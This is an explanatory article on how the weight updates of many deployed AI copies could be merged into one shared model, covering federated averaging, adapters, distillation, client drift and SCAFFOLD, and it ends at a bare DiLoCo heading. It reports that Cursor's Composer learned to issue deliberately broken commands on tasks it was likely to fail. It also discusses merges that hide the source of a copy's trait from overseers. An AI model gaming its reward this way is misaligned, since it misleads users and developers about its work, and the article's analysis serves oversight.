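# Merging what many AI copies learn back into one shared model

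## What merging the learning of many copies would involve

Merging the learning of many copies is a proposed way of training AI systems after their release. Copies of one model would work separately, each adjusting itself to its own experience. From time to time, a developer would combine what they had learned into one shared model, and all the copies would start again from it. Two existing techniques provide most of what this would require. In federated averaging, many devices each train a model on their own data, and a server replaces the shared model with the weighted average of the results. People who adapt language models also use model merging, which combines separately trained versions of a model into one. Neither technique was designed for AI agents that have spent weeks in different jobs, and whether they could keep such agents one mind is an open question. A merge can erase what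 only a few copies learned. It can also carry one copy's hidden trait into the shared model without any record of its source.

### Weights, training and copies

A neural network consists of simple units called neurons and the connections between them. Each connection has a weight, a number that controls how strongly one neuron's activity influences another. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them until the network's outputs become useful. The weights hold everything the network has learned, so Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, written for general readers, describes learning as what happens when a model updates its weights.

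Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. A toy network with a single weight *w* might predict *y* by multiplying an input *x* by *w*, with the squared error, (*wx* − *y*)², as its loss. If *w* is 2 and the training example is *x* = 3, *y* = 9, the network predicts 6 and the loss is 9. The gradient, which is the slope of the loss as *w* changes, is 2(*wx* − *y*)*x*, or −18 here, so raising *w* will lower the error. Training subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the weight. If that multiple is 0.01, *w* moves to 2.18 and the loss falls to about 6.05. Training a large language model repeats these steps with billions of weights, and for most of the training the loss measures how badly the model predicted the next piece of text.

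A trained model is a list of numbers, called weights, so a developer can duplicate it exactly and run it on many machines. A copy is a running instance that starts from the shared model and changes its own weights as it learns. Its update is the difference between its weights after learning and its starting weights.

Suppose a second copy of the toy network also starts at *w* = 2 but sees a different example, *x* = 1, *y* = 4. One training step takes it to 2.04. The two copies' updates are +0.18 and +0.04, and adding their average, +0.11, to the starting weight gives 2.11. A single network trained for one step on both examples together would also reach exactly 2.11, because the gradient of an average loss is the average of the gradients. For one step, averaging the copies' updates gives the same result as training one network on all the data.

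People have no equivalent operation. No two brains have the same wiring, so a connection strength in one has no counterpart in another to average it with. In the summary of *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture*, hosted by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), the AI researcher and Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton argues that knowledge in analog hardware dies with the hardware unless a younger learner picks it up by mimicking the older one's outputs, a "slow and painful process". Digital copies can look at different data and average their weight changes. In his abstract for the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* of June 2025, he calls them "millions of times more efficient than us" at sharing information, but gives no calculation for that figure. His example, the breadth of knowledge in large chatbots, also comes from ordinary large-scale training, where machines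 working on different slices of data typically synchronise after every step, so the copies do not diverge.

### From shared gradients to separate lives

In *What will GPT-2030 look like?* (2023), the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt extended Hinton's argument from training to deployment. Each copy of a future ChatGPT would learn from every conversation it had and send gradient updates to a central server, which would average them and apply the result to all copies. With a million conversations under way at once, the model would take in more than a century of conversation every hour.

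Steinhardt arrived at the figure of a million copies in two ways. First, he forecast that the computing power used to train a 2030 model could run it for 1.8 million years of work at human speed. If training takes less than 1.2 years, the developer must own enough chips to run about 1.5 million copies at once. Second, he assumed that each of ChatGPT's 13 million daily users in January 2023 requested a few minutes' worth of text. A service with twenty times as many users would produce about a million person-days of interaction a day, which he converts to 2,500 years of learning per day (dividing by 365 gives about 2,700).

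These calculations measure the amount of experience, but copies may learn little more from a million similar conversations than from a thousand. Steinhardt responds that developers already average gradients over millions of examples at a time, and that theory predicts little waste below a certain "critical batch size". This is a reasonable answer for copies that report back after each interaction, but it does not cover a copy that has been learning alone for a month.

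Suppose each copy of the toy network trains on its own example until its error reaches zero. The copies settle at *w* = 3 and *w* = 4, which average to 3.5. One learner with all the data would have found 3.1, the best single weight for both examples. The squared error, summed over the two examples, is 2.5 at the average and 0.9 at the best weight. The average is still much better than the starting point, where the error was 13, but it no longer matches the single learner's result. In a real network, the mismatch can be far worse because the meaning of each weight depends on all the others.

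A more ambitious version of the proposal accepts that the copies will grow apart. A laboratory would give every user an agent that keeps learning in its own weights, merge those weights into the shared model, send the improved model back out, and repeat. Within one company, the agents of different departments could learn separately and pass what they learn to a central agent, giving it knowledge of the whole firm. Secrecy and privacy concerns would usually rule this out between companies. The hope that this would work comes from experience with model merging, where averaging separately adapted models often keeps much of what each had gained.

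The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put a version of this idea to Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI co-founder who now runs Safe Superintelligence, in November 2025. Instances of one model would take different jobs across the economy, learn them as people do, and combine what they had learned. The resulting model could do every job, which Patel said would amount to superintelligence even if AI never improved its own software. Sutskever thought broad deployment would likely bring rapid economic growth but declined to say how rapid, since the world is large and its parts move at different speeds. He neither endorsed nor disputed the merging idea, and he estimated that a system that learns as well as a human was 5 to 20 years away.

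Patel returned to the mechanics of merging in August 2026, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*. He conceded that he was glossing over the difference between updating one user's weights and pooling many "weight forks", or diverged copies, back into the main model. He wrote that pooling may be the harder technical problem but that "in due time that too will be solved", and gave no argument for this. He also expects AI minds to become more diverse as their experiences differ. Merging would then offer more benefit but also require reconciling more differences. He estimates that one person running a private set of weights might use hardware a hundred times less efficiently, because hardware runs a given set of weights efficiently only when thousands of requests use it at once. If so, large organisations would be the first to have separate copies.

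Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), had already raised this difficulty with Patel in *Richard Sutton* (2025). He imagined an AI that gains computing power and must choose between enlarging itself and sending a copy to study a new subject on the other side of the planet. He asked whether the original could take the copy back in, or whether the copy would have "changed so much that it can't really be done". He left this open, but warned that what comes back could corrupt the original. He had no such doubts about starting each new agent as a copy of one that has already learned something, which he said would be a huge saving compared with human children, who each start afresh. He also gave a reason why the copies would have something to bring back: the world is too big for anyone to teach an agent everything in advance, so each must learn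 about the particular people and problems it meets.

His question becomes an engineering one when applied to weights. A copy's update has a size and a direction, and a developer can test whether the shared model still works after adding that update along with those of other copies. Whether it does will depend on the merge interval, meaning how much the copies learn between merges, and on how different their work has been.

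### How deployed systems learn now

Most AI products avoid the problem because developers freeze the models' weights at release. A chatbot that seems to remember a user is consulting notes kept in a separate database, as Transformer explains, and such notes are an alternative to merging. Developers have good reason to freeze the weights. A network that trains on something new tends to overwrite what it learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting and first saw in tiny networks more than 35 years ago. A model that learned from every user would also learn from malicious ones. Little had changed by December 2026, when Tech.eu's *Devotion AI Labs emerges from stealth to rethink enterprise AI* (2026) described companies guiding their models again and again, as though the models were new employees. The start-up in that article offers an additional model that learns how the company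 works and refines prompts before the main model receives them.

In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel argues for going back to learning in the weights, partly because working memory cannot grow forever. When Meta's Llama 3 70B reads a text, its working memory grows by 320 kilobytes for every token, which is roughly a word or part of one. Training stored only about 0.075 bits in the weights for each token the model saw, some 35 million times less. But learning in the weights needs far more data than one user's sessions supply. Patel argues that this is why every online-learning system shipped so far has learned the same thing from millions of people. Cursor's code-completion model, Tab, for example, learns from more than 400 million requests a day, always to predict which edits users will accept. If he is right, merging specialist copies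 will not be possible until individual copies can learn enough to specialize.

Cursor also provides the clearest public case of a conversational model whose weights change through use. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours for Composer, the company's coding agent. Cursor collects billions of tokens of user interactions, turns users' responses into reward signals, adjusts all the weights, tests the new version for regressions and releases it. In a live comparison, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These gains are modest, but they were measured on real users rather than a benchmark. Cursor trains one model on one stream of learning, and it keeps the cycle short so that the model in training stays almost identical to the one that generated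 the data. Copies that learned separately for weeks would lose that safeguard.

Other projects cover parts of the cycle. Inc. Russia reported in late 2026 on Trajectory, a start-up whose platform retrains customers' open models on feedback from their own workplaces, which produces diverged versions of a model. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google's Next Update Won't Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*, Google researchers published a "sleep" method in October 2026. The model pauses, moves what it picked up in use into fresh long-term weights, and rehearses on data it generates itself. When it learned new languages one after another, its performance on the earlier ones hardly dropped. The method is still research, and it consolidates one model's own experience. No frontier laboratory appears to have announced a deployed product that runs the whole cycle, in which language-model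 agents learn different jobs separately and then merge.

### Three tests of a merge

Many copies can remain one mind in any useful sense only if the merged model keeps what each copy learned, copies started from it pursue the same aims, and people can trace a change in the model to its source.

A fair test of whether learning survives a merge compares the merged model with each copy on that copy's own work, and with the old shared model to see whether the merge added anything. An average score over all tasks can rise even if one copy's contribution is lost. Suppose one copy in a hundred learns a client's unusual filing rules, which moves one of its weights by 0.5, while the other ninety-nine leave that weight unchanged. A plain average moves the weight by only 0.005. Such dilution usually leads to suppression, the loss in a merge of knowledge or dispositions that only one or a few copies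 had.

Keeping the copies' aims the same is difficult because the merged model may differ from the model whose conduct the developer last checked. Its copies start with identical weights and dispositions, but they begin to diverge again as soon as they learn. At Davos in January 2026, Transformer reported, the computer scientist Yejin Choi pointed out that safety tests done before release may no longer be valid for a model that keeps learning. Patel observes in the Dwarkesh Podcast piece that nearly all present alignment techniques try to make a frozen set of weights behave well. A developer would have to give the same choices to the merged model and to several copies after some time apart, then compare their answers on matters such as what they refuse and whom they obey.

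The toy network shows why it is hard to trace a change in the shared model back to particular copies. Its merged update of +0.11 was the average of +0.18 and +0.04, but two updates of +0.11 would have given the same result, and so would +0.30 and −0.08. The individual updates can't be recovered from the average, so any record of what each copy contributed has to be kept outside the weights, as a stored update for each copy and a log of the experience behind it. Without such a record, a merge can launder a trait, meaning that it passes the trait from one copy into the shared model while hiding its source.

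Tracing a behaviour to its cause takes work even with a single stream of learning. Jackson and colleagues found that Composer had begun to issue deliberately broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor's training data left out examples with invalid commands, so the model never lost reward for issuing them. The engineers could correct this because a single reward process had shaped the behaviour. Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that when several learning systems operate in parallel, "you don't really know who's making the mistakes". He was talking about several systems inside one model, and his point applies even more strongly to a thousand copies working in different offices.

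## Choosing what each copy sends back

A developer chooses what each copy sends back, and that choice limits how much of the copy's learning can reach the shared model and how much of it a person can inspect before the merge. A copy can return its full weights, or just an adapter, a small add-on trained while the main weights stayed fixed. It can send the raw record of its work, which the developer then uses to train the shared model. It can answer questions so that the shared model can be trained to imitate its answers, a method called distillation. It can also write notes for other copies to read.

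What a copy sends back could range from kilobytes to a terabyte. Suppose a model has a trillion weights at one byte each, and a copy reads and writes 100 million tokens in a month, or about 39 a second. The weights take up 1 terabyte, while the month's text takes up about 400 megabytes, at roughly four bytes per token. If the copy instead sends back answers to 10,000 questions at 1,000 tokens each, they take up about 40 megabytes, and 10,000 tokens of notes take up about 40 kilobytes.

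| What the copy returns | Rough size | What it loses | What an overseer can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full weights | 1 terabyte | Nothing, until the merge | Only numbers, but the copy can still be run and questioned |
| Adapter | 4 gigabytes | Changes too complex for the add-on | Only numbers, but the add-on can be switched on and off |
| Raw experience | 400 megabytes of text | Whatever the log omits or retraining fails to extract | Everything, in principle |
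| Answers to imitate | 40 megabytes of text | Whatever the questions fail to draw out | Questions and answers |
| Written notes | 40 kilobytes | Skills that resist description | Everything |

*A collective AI via lifelong learning and sharing at the edge* (Soltoggio, Ben-Iwhiwhu and colleagues, 2024) compares the kinds of information devices can share on bandwidth, computation and privacy. It covers shared-experience lifelong learning, in which many independent devices each learn a series of tasks and pass on what they learn. The paper's general rule is that a device that computes more before sharing has less to send. Raw data takes the most bandwidth and exposes the most private information, while weights are compact but useful only to a receiver with a compatible model.

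That rule suits small models that process images. It reverses for a trillion-weight model that works with text, because a month of text is 2,500 times smaller than the weights. The gap is smaller for video, since a month of continuous recording would come to about 720 gigabytes at roughly a gigabyte an hour.

### Full weights and adapters

If a thousand copies each returned their full weights, at a terabyte per copy, every merge would move a petabyte. Sending only the update does not reduce this by itself, because the update contains one number for every weight. The load is manageable inside a data centre, where a link of 100 gigabits a second carries a terabyte in 80 seconds. A connection of 100 megabits a second would need 22 hours.

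The usual adapter uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA). One layer of a large model might hold its weights in a matrix of 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, or 67.1 million numbers. LoRA keeps that matrix fixed and adds to it the product of two thin matrices, one of 8,192 by 16 and the other of 16 by 8,192. Together they contain 262,144 numbers, 256 times fewer. The 16 is the adapter's rank, which limits what the copy can learn because the product can change the layer's output in at most 16 independent directions. Learning that needs more directions has to be approximated within those 16.

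Adapters also make separate copies cheaper to run, because requests from many customers can share the main weights if each customer's knowledge fits in an adapter. In the Dwarkesh Podcast piece on continual learning, Patel warns that private weights could waste most of a machine's capacity, but he assumes that each customer needs a full set.

Averaging the factors stored in each copy's adapter can erase a change that the copies all learned. For example, one copy might store its change to a single weight as the factors 1 and 1, while another stores it as −1 and −1. Both products are +1, so the copies learned the same change, but averaging the factors gives 0 and 0, which erases it. The developer can avoid this by multiplying out each adapter first and averaging the products. The averaged change may then be too complex to fit in an adapter, because 512 copies with rank-16 adapters could together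 change all 8,192 directions of the matrix. If it doesn't fit, the developer must either write it into the main weights or compress it and lose some of it.

An overseer can't read an adapter or full weights directly, but can run the shared model with and without one copy's adapter and compare its behaviour. Each adapter is only 4 gigabytes, so a developer can keep all of them as a record of what each copy contributed.

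### Sharing modules without merging them

A developer could also skip the averaging and keep the copies' modules side by side. Ge, Li and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Lightweight Learner for Shared Knowledge Lifelong Learning*, on a challenge they called SKILL. It had 102 image-classification tasks, ranging from flowers to dashcam pictures, with 5,033 classes and about two million training images. Every agent used the same pretrained image network, which stayed fixed. For each new task, an agent trained a "head", a final layer that turns the network's 2,048 output numbers into a score for each class. Some versions also trained biases, one extra constant for each of the network's roughly 22,000 neurons.

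The agent then broadcast the head with a summary of the task's images, either 25 statistical clusters or five sample pictures per class. Receiving agents stored the heads and summaries in a bank. For each new image, they used the summaries to guess its task and loaded the matching head.

Sharing each task took between 0.8 and 1.8 megabytes, against 91.6 megabytes for the whole network, and the receiving agents did little more than store what arrived. After all 102 tasks, the agents classified between 67% and 72% of test images correctly. The best of eight earlier methods, which used a different underlying network, reached 56% even though the researchers supplied the task each image came from. The biases added about three percentage points but took some 90 times the training computation. According to USC Viterbi, the engineering school where the work took place, 102 agents learning one task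 each finished 101.5 times faster than one agent learning them all.

Because nothing was averaged, one agent's head could not damage another's. All the decline came from choosing the wrong head. With 102 tasks in the bank, the better method picked the right task for 87.1% of images, and Ge and colleagues extrapolated that about 500 tasks would be realistic. Each head also kept its label, so a bad one could be found and removed. This design protects against suppression and laundering about as well as any could.

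It achieves this by leaving the shared network unchanged, and it needs tasks with clean boundaries, which office work seldom has. Some learning did transfer between tasks. When the researchers started a classifier for indoor scenes from the weights of similar classes in an older task, it reached 71% accuracy from three images per class, compared with 52% from a random start, but another pair of tasks showed almost no gain. Storage is also a problem for language models, since a thousand 4-gigabyte adapters would be four times the size of the model they extend.

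Soltoggio and colleagues, who include two of the SKILL researchers, want such agents to stay independent and keep their own objectives, which they regard as a safeguard against a few large, centralised models. They also warn that a false or malicious skill could spread among the agents before any person intervened, and that removing a few agents would not remove the skill. They propose that agents test what they receive before using it. A central merge lets the developer run such tests in one place, but an error that passes them reaches every copy at once.

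### Notes and the saxophone

Notes are by far the smallest report and the easiest to read. In a June 2025 post for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel argued that they can't convey every skill. A child learns the saxophone by blowing into it, listening and adjusting. Patel compared this with a method in which each student gets one attempt and is sent away at the first mistake, and the next student reads written instructions about what went wrong before trying to play Charlie Parker. He thinks no refinement of the instructions would make this work, because the skill has to build up in the player. He also found that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, would sometimes undo an optimisation they had worked out together, because the summary of their session had left out the reason for it.

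The analogy is weaker than it looks, because training has already given a language model most of the general skills that the saxophone student lacks. The notes may only have to supply local facts. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar case to Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026. He said that a context of a million tokens can hold what a person would take days or weeks to read, and that this, combined with the broad knowledge from training, "may just be enough" for systems that match a whole country of experts. Coding agents, for example, read the codebase and learn in minutes what a new employee takes months to absorb.

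Patel replied that programming is unusual because its memory is already written down, and that models get worse as their context fills. Amodei considered the second problem one of engineering, since a model trained on short contexts will struggle with long ones. He also thought researchers had a good chance of solving continual learning itself within a year or two. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, raised a different objection beneath Patel's original post, arguing that people improve at work mostly by noticing what went well and adjusting, and that reinforcement learning could do the same for AI. He thought models judged their own work poorly and needed too many examples, but that both problems were easing.

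Later experiments favour written experience more than the saxophone argument would suggest. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), agents with fixed weights stored verdicts and corrections from earlier tasks in an external memory. With this memory, Mistral Large, one of the models tested, succeeded on a single try 2.6 times as often as a baseline that searched a fixed set of documents, and it solved 22 of 84 previously unsolved tasks. The stored experience also helped a different model from the one that had gathered it, which a weight update generally cannot do. These results measure task success, whereas many memory benchmarks, as *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out, test only whether an agent can recall its history, not whether that history improves what it does next.

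*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) reports a more controlled comparison. The researchers gave Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small language model, 109 tasks in four settings: a code repository, a file system, a simulated laboratory and a financial database. The agent worked through the tasks one at a time, making 16 parallel attempts at each. The researchers scored those attempts before the agent could learn from them, so the scores reflected learning from earlier tasks only. The agent succeeded 28.8% of the time without learning and 49.4% with the best policy for keeping past attempts in its context. Adding a rank-32 adapter trained by reinforcement learning raised the success rate to 51.6%.

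Agents that could see past attempts looked up fewer things, but they often skipped inspecting and checking the current task. The small extra gain came from reinforcement learning restoring much of that checking without bringing back the needless lookups. This kind of working habit is close to what Patel meant by a skill, and the weights carried it better than the text did.

The experiment is weaker evidence about a thousand copies working for months, because each setting had at most 44 tasks and each agent kept its own attempts word for word. A thousand copies writing 10,000 tokens each would produce 10 million tokens, ten times what a million-token context holds, so each copy would have to search the pooled notes and might miss the one it needed. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes a cautionary result from Google research. A model learned two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang,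 from its context, but lost the first when it learned the second. Adding components that update their own weights at different speeds almost restored what the model had lost.

Pooled notes also need filtering. The method in *Live-Evo* (2026) drafts a note after a poor result, reruns the task with it, and stores the note only if the score improves by a statistically significant margin. An overseer can then read each stored note along with its measured effect on the score.

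### Teaching the shared model by imitation

Distillation moves learning into the weights without averaging any weights, by training a student model to reproduce a teacher's outputs. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) describes what distinguishes the recent methods, which use one model as both teacher and student. As teacher, the model is given extra information, such as the answer to a problem, and scores text that it wrote as student without that information.

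For a merge, the extra material would be what a copy had learned. The shared model attempts a task from the copy's job. A second instance with the copy's record in its context, or the copy itself, then gives its own probability for each token in the attempt. Training narrows the gap between the two sets of probabilities, which developers often measure as

D = Σ *p*(student) × ln[*p*(student) / *p*(teacher)],

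summed over the possible next tokens. If the student gives two candidate tokens a probability of 0.5 each while the teacher gives them 0.9 and 0.1, D is about 0.51. Once the student has moved to 0.8 and 0.2, D is about 0.04. Each copy can teach on questions from its own job, so copies conflict only where their jobs overlap. They need not have comparable weights, or even the same design.

Sending a probability for every possible token would take a lot of data. With 100,000 possible tokens at one byte each, the 10 million tokens of answers in the worked case would grow to a terabyte, as much as the full weights. A developer would normally send only the text or the few most likely tokens at each point, or run the teacher next to the student.

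Patel favours this route in the Dwarkesh Podcast piece on learning on the job. He imagines an AI that works alongside a user for a week and receives a thumbs up, after which the base model absorbs what the session taught. He argues that training the model to predict the whole transcript would be a poor substitute, since nobody gets better at a job by memorising every word spoken there. Scoring each token also gives far more guidance than one reward at the end. He concedes that once the student goes wrong, the teacher is scoring a path it would never have taken. A possible remedy is for the teacher to rewrite the attempt from the mistake onward.

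*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) tested a model that taught itself with demonstrations in its context. It learned new tasks better than a model given ordinary fine-tuning on the same demonstrations, and it forgot much less. It also learned several skills in sequence without getting worse at the earlier ones. Other results are more mixed. When Mirtaheri and colleagues added self-distillation to agents that already kept past attempts in context, it helped under some policies but not others. In *Route to Remember* (2026), a memory distilled into weights did well on recent material but lost facts as they aged, and it could not detect when it had never been given a fact. The paper proposes putting common knowledge into the weights, keeping a text store beside them, and checking the weights' answers against the store.

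*Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) describes a method that repeatedly extracts lessons from an agent's deployment and distils them into the weights. With many copies, lessons would be lost mainly through the choice of training questions. If no question calls for the unusual filing rules that one copy learned, the shared model won't be trained on them. An overseer can spot such gaps by reading every question and answer, but harmless-looking answers can still pass on hidden traits.

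### Retraining on everything as the standard

Pooling the raw experience and continuing to train the shared model on all of it is the cleanest standard for judging a weight merge. Both methods start from the same weights and use the same experience, so a difference in the results comes from how they combine the learning. Comparing the merge with the old shared model is a weaker test, because a merge that captured a tenth of the possible gain would still pass. Specialist copies may be an unreachable standard for any single model if their jobs require incompatible changes to the weights. Retraining on the pooled experience shows how much of a merge's shortfall against the specialists is due to that conflict.

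For each copy's job, let S be the old shared model's error, P the error after pooled retraining and M the error after the merge. The share of the available gain that the merge kept is

(S − M) / (S − P).

The toy network's total error fell from 13 to 0.9 with retraining and to 2.5 with averaging, so the merge kept 87% of the gain. That total obscures a loss for the first copy. The merge kept only 76% of the gain on the first copy's example, but 118% on the second's, where it beat retraining.

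Retraining does not set an upper limit on performance, as that 118% shows, and it can also neglect rare experience. If one copy in a hundred learned the filing rules, examples of those rules make up about 1% of the pooled data. But training keeps adjusting the model on those examples for as long as it gets them wrong, while a plain average divides that copy's finished update by a hundred and makes no further correction.

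Retraining from scratch at every merge would be too expensive. Soltoggio and colleagues cite more than $100 million for developing and training GPT-4, and in SKILL, rehearsing all the old data alongside each new task would have made training take more than 5,000 times as long. Continuing from existing weights costs much less, though it still requires some old data to prevent forgetting. Logs also become less useful with age, because reinforcement learning works best on the model's own recent attempts, which is why Cursor keeps its cycle short.

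Raw experience is the most complete record an overseer can have, but it is far too long to read. A thousand copies producing 100 million tokens each per month would generate about 75 billion words. Reading one month's output at 250 words a minute without stopping would take a person about 570 years. In practice, overseers would search the log after something goes wrong.

Law or confidentiality often forbids pooling real logs, especially between companies. A developer can still run the comparison on public data. The developer would train a few copies on shares of the data as uneven as real jobs would produce, merge them, and train another copy of the starting model on all the data.

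## Setting how long the copies learn apart

A developer has to decide how long the copies learn before merging them. Merging after every training step keeps their weights close together, but the developer has to collect, test and send out a new model each time. Merging once a month gives each copy time to learn its job, but it also lets the weights diverge. Most of the evidence on this choice comes from research on two other problems: training a shared model on private data that stays on people's phones, and training one language model in several data centres at once.

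### Federated averaging

Google researchers proposed federated averaging so that phones could improve a shared model without uploading the photos and messages stored on them. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, describe a procedure that repeats the same round many times:

1. The server picks a random fraction of the phones, often a tenth, and sends each of them the current shared weights.
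2. Each phone trains those weights on its own data in small batches, going through the data a fixed number of times.
3. Each phone returns its new weights.
4. The server replaces the shared model with the average of the returned weights, counting each phone in proportion to how many examples it holds.

If phone *k* holds *n*ₖ of the *n* examples and finishes with weights *w*ₖ, the new shared weights are Σ (*n*ₖ/*n*) × *w*ₖ. Every phone starts the round from the same weights, because averaging can fail badly if they start from different ones.

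A phone that goes through its 600 examples 20 times in batches of 10 takes 1,200 training steps in one round. If each phone took a single step on all its data, the round would match ordinary training on the pooled data, as it did for the toy network. Steinhardt's proposal is close to this extreme. At the other extreme, every copy trains until it stops improving and the server averages once. McMahan and colleagues note that, even for simple problems with evenly divided data, the result can in the worst case be no better than a model trained on one phone.

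Longer local training reduced the number of rounds more when the phones held similar data. In one simulation, 100 phones each held 600 images of handwritten digits and trained a network of 1.7 million weights. With similar data, reaching 99% accuracy took 626 rounds with one step per round and 18 rounds with 1,200 steps, a 35-fold reduction. When most phones held images of only two digits, it took 483 and 173 rounds, a 2.8-fold reduction.

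The results for language were more encouraging. McMahan and colleagues treated each of 1,146 speaking roles in Shakespeare's plays as a phone and trained a small network to predict the next character. With about 37 steps a round instead of one, the network needed 41 rounds instead of 3,906. When they shuffled the lines evenly among the phones, the gain was smaller, from 2,488 rounds to 192. They suspected the gain was larger without shuffling because a few roles had enough text to make long local training worthwhile. But when phones went over the same lines very many times between merges, the shared model's accuracy could stall or collapse, so they suggested reducing local training as the model improves.

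McMahan and colleagues also designed the procedure so that the server doesn't need to keep an update after using it or know which phone sent it, and they suggested sending updates through an anonymising network such as Tor. This protects phone owners, but with deployed agents it would remove the record an overseer needs to trace a trait to its source. A developer who used their averaging method for agents would have to leave this part out.

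### How two copies drift

In client drift, copies with different data each move toward the weights that suit their own data, so the average of those weights can miss the best weights for all the data together. In the toy network, the two fully trained copies averaged to 3.5, although the best shared weight was 3.1. A second example shows how the merge interval affects the size of this error.

Suppose two copies share a single weight *w*. Copy A's job gives it a loss of ½*w*², and copy B's job gives it a loss of 4.5(*w* − 10)². A's loss is lowest at *w* = 0 and B's at *w* = 10, and B's loss rises nine times as steeply as A's as *w* moves away from each copy's optimum. The gradients are *w* for A and 9(*w* − 10) for B. They cancel at *w* = 9, the best shared weight, where A's loss is 40.5, B's is 4.5 and the total is 45.

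With a step size of 0.1, each training step multiplies A's weight by 0.9 and reduces B's distance from 10 to a tenth of what it was. After *H* steps from a shared weight *w*, the copies are at

A: 0.9ᴴ × *w*
B: 10 − 0.1ᴴ × (10 − *w*).

The shared weight stops changing when the average of these two equals *w*, which gives

*w* = 10(1 − 0.1ᴴ) / (2 − 0.9ᴴ − 0.1ᴴ).

If the copies merge after every step, the shared weight settles at exactly 9, the best value. From there, one step takes A to 8.1 and B to 9.9, which average to 9 again. If they merge after every ten steps, A moves from 9 to 3.14 and B almost exactly to 10. The merged weight is then 6.57, and further rounds bring it down to 6.06.

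| Steps between merges | Shared weight settles at | A's loss | B's loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.00 | 40.5 | 4.5 | 45.0 |
| 2 | 8.39 | 35.2 | 11.7 | 46.9 |
| 5 | 7.09 | 25.2 | 38.0 | 63.2 |
| 10 | 6.06 | 18.3 | 70.0 | 88.3 |
| 30 | 5.11 | 13.0 | 107.7 | 120.7 |
| Until training is complete | 5.00 | 12.5 | 112.5 | 125.0 |

The 45 in the top row comes from the conflict between the two jobs, and no way of training a single weight could remove it. Drift adds about 43 with ten steps between merges and 80 with complete local training. The total also hides a difference between the copies. A does better the longer they stay apart, because a plain average lies nearer to A's optimum than the best shared weight does, so B accounts for the whole increase. A developer who tested only A's job would conclude that long intervals help.

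Smaller steps reduce drift. With a step size of 0.01 and ten steps between merges, the shared weight settles at 8.65 and the total loss is 45.6, close to the minimum. But the weight takes more merges to settle, because each merge closes only 35% of the remaining distance to the settling point, compared with 83% at the larger step size. Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues proved in *SCAFFOLD* (2019) that federated averaging can't avoid this trade-off in general. For some smooth, bowl-shaped losses, its error shrinks no faster than the inverse square of the number of merges, however many steps the copies take in between. This holds even if every copy reports each time and the gradients contain no random noise.

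### What uneven data did to early networks

*Federated Learning with Non-IID Data* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2018) reported the first systematic measurements of this problem in neural networks. The team divided each of three datasets among ten simulated devices and compared federated averaging with ordinary training on the pooled data. In the most extreme split, each device held examples of only one class, such as one kind of object or one spoken word. Accuracy was then up to 11 percentage points lower than in ordinary training for handwritten digits, 51 for small photographs and 55 for spoken keywords. When each device held two classes, the gaps were about 2, 16 and 15 points.

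Most of the loss in accuracy came when the skew was most extreme. Zhao and colleagues measured the skew by adding up, over the ten classes, the difference between a device's share of each class and the overall share. The score is 0 for an even split and 1.8 for a device with a single class. Accuracy on the photographs was 81% at a score of 0, 74% at 1.44, 54% at 1.76 and 44% at 1.8. Jobs that overlap even slightly may therefore be much easier to merge than jobs with nothing in common.

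Two other findings are directly relevant to deployed copies. Shortening the interval between merges from five passes through the data to one did not help, so a single pass was already long enough to cause the damage. Starting from a good shared model did not prevent it either, since a network that ordinary training had already made competent got worse when federated averaging continued its training on skewed photographs.

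Zhao and colleagues reduced the problem by giving every device the same small set of examples covering all the classes. A set 5% the size of the full data raised accuracy on the photographs by about 30%. Deployed copies could similarly practise a common set of tasks between merges, so that no copy trains only on its own job.

These results are of historical interest. The networks were small, most of them learned from scratch, and the data was divided more unevenly among devices than it would be in most jobs. A device that has only seen cats can lower its error by answering "cat" every time, and all ten devices were learning similarly useless habits.

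### Correcting the drift

Karimireddy and colleagues, whose method is also called SCAFFOLD, cancel each copy's pull toward its own data while it trains. Each copy *i* keeps an estimate *cᵢ* of the gradient on its own data, and the server keeps the average *c* of all these estimates. The copy then replaces its own pull with the common one at every step:

*w* ← *w* − step size × (own gradient − *cᵢ* + *c*).

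In the example, the best shared weight is 9, where A's gradient is 9, B's is −9 and their average is 0. With those values as the corrections, A's corrected gradient is *w* − 9 and B's is 9(*w* − 10) + 9, which equals 9(*w* − 9). Both are zero at *w* = 9, so both copies stay at the best shared weight without drifting, however long they train. *Scaffold with Stochastic Gradients* (2025) calls this the ideal correction because it sends every copy to the same optimum.

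Nobody knows the best shared weights in advance, so SCAFFOLD estimates the corrections from earlier rounds. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that it converges no matter how different the copies' data are, at least as fast as ordinary training with large batches. Each copy has to store its correction between rounds and send back a second set of numbers as large as its update. If a copy's job changes, its stored correction will be out of date.

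The correction has another drawback for copies at work. A copy that stays at 9 has a loss of 40.5 on A's job, which free training would have reduced to 0. SCAFFOLD improves the shared model by preventing the copies from specialising. That suits phones training a keyboard model for everyone, but not a law firm that needs its agent to be good at the firm's own work this week. A developer could get both a specialised copy and a better shared model by training twice on the same experience, once freely for the copy's own use and once with the correction for the merge.

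### DiLoCo

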